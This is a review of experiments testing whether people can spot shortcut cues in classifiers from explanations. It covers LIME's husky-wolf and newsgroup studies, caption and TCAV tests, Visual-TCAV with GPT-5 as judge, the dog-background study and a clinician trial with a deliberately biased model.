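The most encouraging result comes from a small experiment by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*. They deliberately trained a bad classifier, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. It was a simple classifier that used features from an early layer of Google's Inception network. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

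The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions. Eight were right, but the classifier called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The researchers asked the students whether they trusted the algorithm to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then showed the same photographs with LIME explanations and repeated the questions. Three independent evaluators read the students' answers and decided who had named snow or the background as a possible cue.

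| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The conditions were close to ideal for noticing the cue. The classifier relied almost entirely on snow, which covered a large area and is obviously not part of a wolf. The classifier's answers matched the presence or absence of snow in all ten photographs, so students could work out the cue without a heatmap, and 12 of them suspected it.

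The experiment had no group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations. Some students might have thought of the snow on a second look, especially after being asked how the algorithm worked, but a second look alone probably wouldn't have raised the number who named snow from 12 to 25. The experiment also didn't include a reliable classifier for comparison, so the fall in trust could partly reflect a general dislike of LIME's pictures.

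### Choosing between two classifiers

Ribeiro and colleagues did include a better model in another experiment, on text. Two classifiers sorted messages from online newsgroups into Christianity and atheism. One was trained on the original messages, which contain giveaways such as email headers and authors' names, and the other on a version with many of these removed. The first classifier scored higher on the newsgroup test set (94.0% against 88.6%) but lower on web pages about the same two subjects (57.3% against 69.0%).

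Online workers with no particular knowledge of machine learning saw explanations from both classifiers side by side and chose the one they expected to do better in the real world. Each worker saw at most six documents, with at most six highlighted words in each. In some versions of the experiment the documents were random, and in others a procedure called submodular pick chose them. If $W_{ij}$ is the size of the score of word $j$ in document $i$, the procedure looks for the set of documents $V$ with the largest

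$$c(V) = \sum_j \mathbf{1}[\text{some } i \in V \text{ has } W_{ij} > 0]\; I_j, \qquad I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}.$$

The procedure counts each word once, no matter how many of the chosen documents contain it, so it avoids showing the same explanation repeatedly. If the explanations for two messages highlight an email header and the explanation for a third highlights "church", it would choose the third message and one of the first two over the first two together.

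Workers were good at picking the better classifier with every version of the explanations, and they did best when LIME produced the explanations and submodular pick chose the examples. The choice of examples therefore affects whether people notice a fault.

Other workers looked at explanations of the worse classifier and deleted words that they thought shouldn't matter. Three rounds of this took each chain of workers about 11 minutes in total, and the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages. Ribeiro and colleagues didn't give anyone a list of the classifier's words without explanations, so common sense about which words relate to religion may account for much of the gain.

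### Captions and photographs

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, found that people could learn almost nothing from two common kinds of heatmap. They used photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture. They made four versions of this training data and trained one network on each. In one version, the caption always named the right class. In the other three, they replaced some or all of the captions with random words such as "rabbit".

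A network could learn from the photograph, the caption or both. To find out which, the researchers tested each network on pictures without captions. If accuracy stayed high, they counted the photograph as more important. For cabs, accuracy stayed high in all four networks. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions was higher in networks trained with less reliable captions, so some networks had depended on the caption.

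Fifty online workers then looked at heatmaps from the networks trained with always-correct and always-random captions. Each worker saw only one network and did six tasks, one for each combination of three classes and two methods (Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad). Each task showed four pictures with their heatmaps. The worker rated from 1 to 10 how important the photograph and the caption each were to the model, and rated their own confidence on a five-point scale.

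The workers gave the more important cue the higher rating 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With about 300 answers, the standard error is roughly 3 percentage points, so the difference is well within chance. Two random ratings would tie a tenth of the time, and the paper doesn't explain how ties were counted. Workers were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so their confidence wouldn't have identified the bad readings.

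Some of the errors were consistent, which the average doesn't show. In more than half of the conditions, the workers either saw no significant difference or identified the wrong cue. Whenever one method led them to the right cue, the other did not. For cabs, workers who saw heatmaps of the network with reliable captions thought that the caption mattered more, perhaps because the printed letters stood out, like the watermarks in the previous section.

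High accuracy without captions shows that a network can classify the photograph alone, but the network might still rely on the caption when both are present. A picture of a cab with the caption "zebra" would have tested this directly. The caption's true importance is therefore less certain for the network trained with reliable captions than for the one trained with random captions, because random captions don't help predict the class.

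### Concept vectors

Been Kim and colleagues proposed to replace the heatmap with a number for each concept a person cares about. Their method is TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), the concept test from the previous section. It takes one set of pictures that show the concept, for instance stripes, and one set of random pictures, and works as follows:

1. Run both sets through the network and record the activations of one layer.
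2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction $v$ at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the concept, is the concept activation vector.
3. For each picture $x$ of a class, such as zebras, calculate how the class score changes when the activations move a little in that direction:

$$S(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v,$$

where $f(x)$ holds the layer's activations and $h$ turns them into the class score.

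4. Report the share of the pictures for which $S(x)$ is positive. This is the TCAV score.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, the concept vector is (0.6, 0.8), and the gradient for one picture is (2, −1). Then $S = 1.2 - 0.8 = 0.4$, so more of the concept would raise the class score. If $S$ is positive for 90 out of 100 pictures, the TCAV score is 0.9.

Even a meaningless collection of pictures produces a vector, so Been Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures. They keep a concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5. In their zebra example, this test removed misleading results for "dotted" and kept "striped".

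In the caption experiment, TCAV scores closely followed the networks' accuracy. But the online workers read heatmaps and never saw the TCAV scores, so the experiment doesn't show that people understand concept scores better than heatmaps. The one example of an expert using concept scores is encouraging but informal. A model that graded eye disease from photographs often mistook mild cases for moderate ones. TCAV found that the model associated mild disease with a kind of damage that doctors associate with a higher grade, and the doctor who saw this result wanted the model to give that damage less weight.

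TCAV counts only the signs of the sensitivities, so it can't distinguish a small effect from a large one. If, in every picture, more grass would raise the network's score for "golf ball" slightly and more dimples would raise it a lot, both concepts get a TCAV score of 1. A user could conclude that a network relies on a tag when the tag has only a trivial effect.

### A repetition with a language model as the reader

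De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024) show this weakness in their paper *Visual-TCAV*, using a design similar to the caption experiment. They marked pictures of cucumbers, taxis and zebras with a letter in a coloured square, and trained five networks with tags on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the pictures. They then tested each network on pictures with the wrong tag, such as a taxi marked "Z", so the tag and the object indicated different classes. Accuracy on these test pictures fell as the share of tagged training pictures rose. TCAV still gave high scores to both tags and objects in every network trained with tags.

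Their own method gives each concept a size as well as a direction. It calculates

$$a = \sum_u M_u \sum_i p_i\, \mathrm{IG}_{u,i},$$

where $M_u$ is how strongly the concept appears at position $u$, $p_i$ is how closely feature map $i$ goes with the concept, and $\mathrm{IG}_{u,i}$ is the Integrated Gradients score of that feature map at that position. The user gets this number together with a map of where the network finds the concept.

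De Santis and colleagues then tested which explanations made clear whether the tag or the object mattered more. The judge was GPT-5, a language model that can read images, and no people took part. They added this test in a later version of the paper, which first appeared in 2024. GPT-5 judged 60 pictures with each of three methods, for both the network trained without tags and the network trained with tags on every picture.

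| Explanation | Correct | "Don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Visual-TCAV | 98.3% | 0.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 71.7% | 15.0% |
| Integrated Gradients | 65.8% | 0.0% |

The design of the comparison favours Visual-TCAV. For that method, GPT-5 received a separate map and number for the tag and for the object, along with example pictures of each concept, so it could pick the larger number. For the other methods, it received one heatmap. Answers of "don't know" also counted as wrong. Without those answers, Grad-CAM's maps led to the right conclusion 84% of the time.

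De Santis and colleagues note that their conclusion agrees with the human experiment. The agreement is only loose, since GPT-5 did clearly better than chance with both kinds of heatmap and the online workers did not. The GPT-5 experiment also used coloured squares instead of captions as tags, and different networks, both of which had an extreme preference for one cue. Because it didn't include people, it can't show whether GPT-5 reads heatmaps better than they do or had easier ones to read.

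### Dogs on planted backgrounds

A reader can also understand a heatmap and still approve the model. To investigate this, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) first trained a network on birds pasted in front of a sky and dogs pasted in front of a bamboo forest. When the network was shown the backgrounds without animals, it labelled 97% of them as the animal they had been paired with, so it had learned to use the backgrounds.

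The researchers compared heatmaps from 15 methods with an ideal map that marks only the background. The similarity (SSIM) was between 0.44 and 0.70 for 13 of the methods and below 0.1 for the other two. They conclude that the maps reveal the background cue. However, they don't report the same comparison for a network trained on ordinary backgrounds. That comparison matters because, in their 2022 experiments with tags, maps of clean networks could mark a planted cue almost as much as maps of networks that relied on it.

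The study with people used a different network, which recognised ten breeds of dog. The shortcut version was trained on images in which each breed had its own background, such as blue sky for Chihuahuas and snow for Great Pyrenees. The 54 participants came from a university mailing list, and more than 80% had some experience with machine learning. They acted as quality testers at a company that sells such models. They saw four dogs at a time, with the network's answers and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how ready the model was for sale.

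| Heatmap | Normal network, mean (median) | Shortcut network, mean (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 3.88 (4) | 2.35 (2) |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 (4) | 1.98 (2) |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 (3) | 3.05 (3) |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people were unsure about the shortcut network and didn't convincingly reject it. The ratings are a little more favourable to heatmaps than this conclusion, since participants rated the shortcut network at least 1.5 points below the normal one with input gradients and SmoothGrad. With Integrated Gradients, they rated it slightly above the normal one, so those maps didn't help.

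For all three methods, most participants reported that the shortcut network's heatmaps did not highlight the part of the picture they expected, but some still recommended the model. The network's answers may have reassured them, because the test pictures had the same planted backgrounds as the training pictures and the network could classify them well. Participants firmly rejected models trained on random labels and models with a scrambled last layer, mainly because the breed names were wrong.

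Every participant saw heatmaps, so we don't know how they would have rated the shortcut network from its answers alone. The planted backgrounds were also visible in the pictures, and seeing several dogs in unlikely places might have made participants suspicious even without heatmaps. Participants could judge the network's answers because the dog breeds were common. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that people may rely less on the answers in tasks where they can't judge them.

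### Clinicians and a biased model

Doctors often have to use a model's answer without knowing whether it is right. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a randomised experiment with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be a cause.

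Every clinician first assessed two patients without AI. Then 231 clinicians saw a model's predictions for six patients, and 226 saw the same kind of predictions with heatmaps. The researchers used an ordinary model for three of the six patients and a deliberately biased one for the other three. According to the trade publication Periop Leader (2023), one biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or older.

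Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows the change from that figure in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The harm from the biased model was far larger than the benefit from the ordinary one. Heatmaps recovered only about two points of the loss, an improvement that was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so heatmaps could have slightly increased the loss or reversed more than half of it, but the experiment rules out a full recovery.

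The problem was visible in the heatmaps. Michigan Engineering, the news service of the researchers' university, describes a patient without pneumonia whose heatmap highlighted features of age outside the lungs, such as bone density. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. Jabbour's explanation, in Inside Precision Medicine's *Clinicians struggle to spot biases in AI diagnostic model despite explanatory data*, is that "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating".

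Recognising the bias is difficult because a heatmap shows which part of the image influenced the model, but not which property of that part. A highlighted shoulder could mean that the model uses bone density, a printed marker nearby or the position of the arm. A clinician has to think of age, realise that the model uses it as evidence of pneumonia, and then discount the prediction for this patient. A highlighted patch of snow behind a wolf is much easier to interpret.

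Heatmaps may not add much even when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with a model's predictions, and 88.5% when SmoothGrad heatmaps were added, but the last increase was not statistically significant. The surgeons always worked in that order, so practice could account for some of the gains. In a survey covered by the same review, 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM explanations highly for trust and ease of understanding, but a survey can't show whether they would notice a fault.

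### Comparing the designs

These experiments asked people to do different things, which probably explains much of the disagreement between them.

| Experiment | What the readers had to do | Sound model for comparison | Condition without heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | Name the cue and say whether they trust the model | No | Yes, the same people beforehand |
| Newsgroup messages | Choose the better of two models | Yes, side by side | No |
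| Captions | Rate the importance of two known cues | No | No |
| Dog breeds | Decide whether a model is ready to sell | Yes, shown separately | No |
| Clinicians | Diagnose patients | Yes, for other patients | Yes, a random half of the clinicians |

Only the clinician experiment randomly assigned people to see heatmaps or not, so it is the best evidence about the effect of adding them. But it measured diagnoses, and a clinician may distrust a model and still be influenced by its prediction. The students in the husky experiment did not classify animals with the model's help. If they had, they might have correctly named snow as the feature the model used and still followed some of its wrong answers.

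### Failures of the map and failures of the reader

People miss a shortcut either because the heatmap didn't show it or because they didn't use what it showed. Suppose (with invented numbers) that heatmaps clearly mark the cue for 80% of shortcut models, and that readers identify a clearly marked cue half the time. Readers would then find 40% of the shortcuts, and training them could raise this to 80% at most. If the heatmaps marked the cue for only 10% of the models, training readers would barely help.

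The caption experiment was mainly a failure of the maps. Even Been Kim and colleagues found it unclear from the heatmaps that the networks relied more on the photographs of cabs than on the captions. A worker who assumed that a highlighted caption was important was reading the map in the ordinary way, and reading it more carefully would not have corrected the mistake.

In the clinician experiment, at least some of the maps highlighted areas outside the lungs, so the readers or the format were more at fault than the maps. The dog experiment is a mixed case. Most people read the shortcut network's maps well enough to notice that they were odd, but disagreed about what to do next. The Integrated Gradients maps also gave people little reason to approve the normal network, so those maps probably looked odd for both networks.

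A cleaner way to separate the two would be to show readers a hand-drawn ideal map that marks exactly the cue the model is known to use. If they still approve the model, the attribution method can't be at fault. None of these experiments included such a map.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested real explanations on a simulated reader instead of a person. They declared a random quarter of the words in product reviews untrustworthy. The simulated reader recognised every such word in an explanation and rejected a prediction if removing those words would change it. LIME did better than three simpler methods, but this result is an upper limit on what people could achieve with the same explanations, because a person has to work out which words are untrustworthy and may not bother to check.

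### What training, comparison and direct questions change

Knowing about machine learning doesn't seem to be enough. All of the husky students had taken a course in it and most participants in the dog experiment had some experience of it, yet the dog group was much less decisive. The newsgroup workers had no such experience and did well. None of these experiments randomly assigned half of the participants to practice reading heatmaps of good and bad models, so the effect of training remains unmeasured. Practice with feedback might help clinicians in particular, who know what pneumonia looks like but rarely learn how a model fails.

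A comparison model probably helps more. In the newsgroup experiment, workers could see that one classifier relied on names and headers while the other relied on words about religion, so they didn't have to decide how much reliance on headers is too much. People choosing between two models also know that one is better, which makes the task easier than judging a single model that may be fine. A hospital with only one model can't make this comparison, though it could ask the supplier for heatmaps from an earlier version or from a model trained on different data.

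Direct questions have a more limited effect. When asked how the classifier worked, 12 of the 27 students in the husky study named the snow before they saw any explanation. But when Been Kim and colleagues asked explicitly about the caption and the photograph, the answers were no better than guesses. Drawing attention to a cue with a question doesn't supply evidence missing from the map. The warning in Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 study also made no difference to how people with heatmaps rated the shortcut network.

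Showing people a different kind of picture may work better than asking them a different question. The systematic review also describes a study that randomly assigned 118 people without medical training to LIME, LRP or counterfactual pictures. A counterfactual picture is a version of a scan altered so that the model gives a different answer. The counterfactual group reported better understanding, more trust and more satisfaction. An altered scan can show a property such as bone density, which a hot spot can't. But these results are the participants' opinions of the explanations, and the workers in the caption experiment were also confident in wrong readings.
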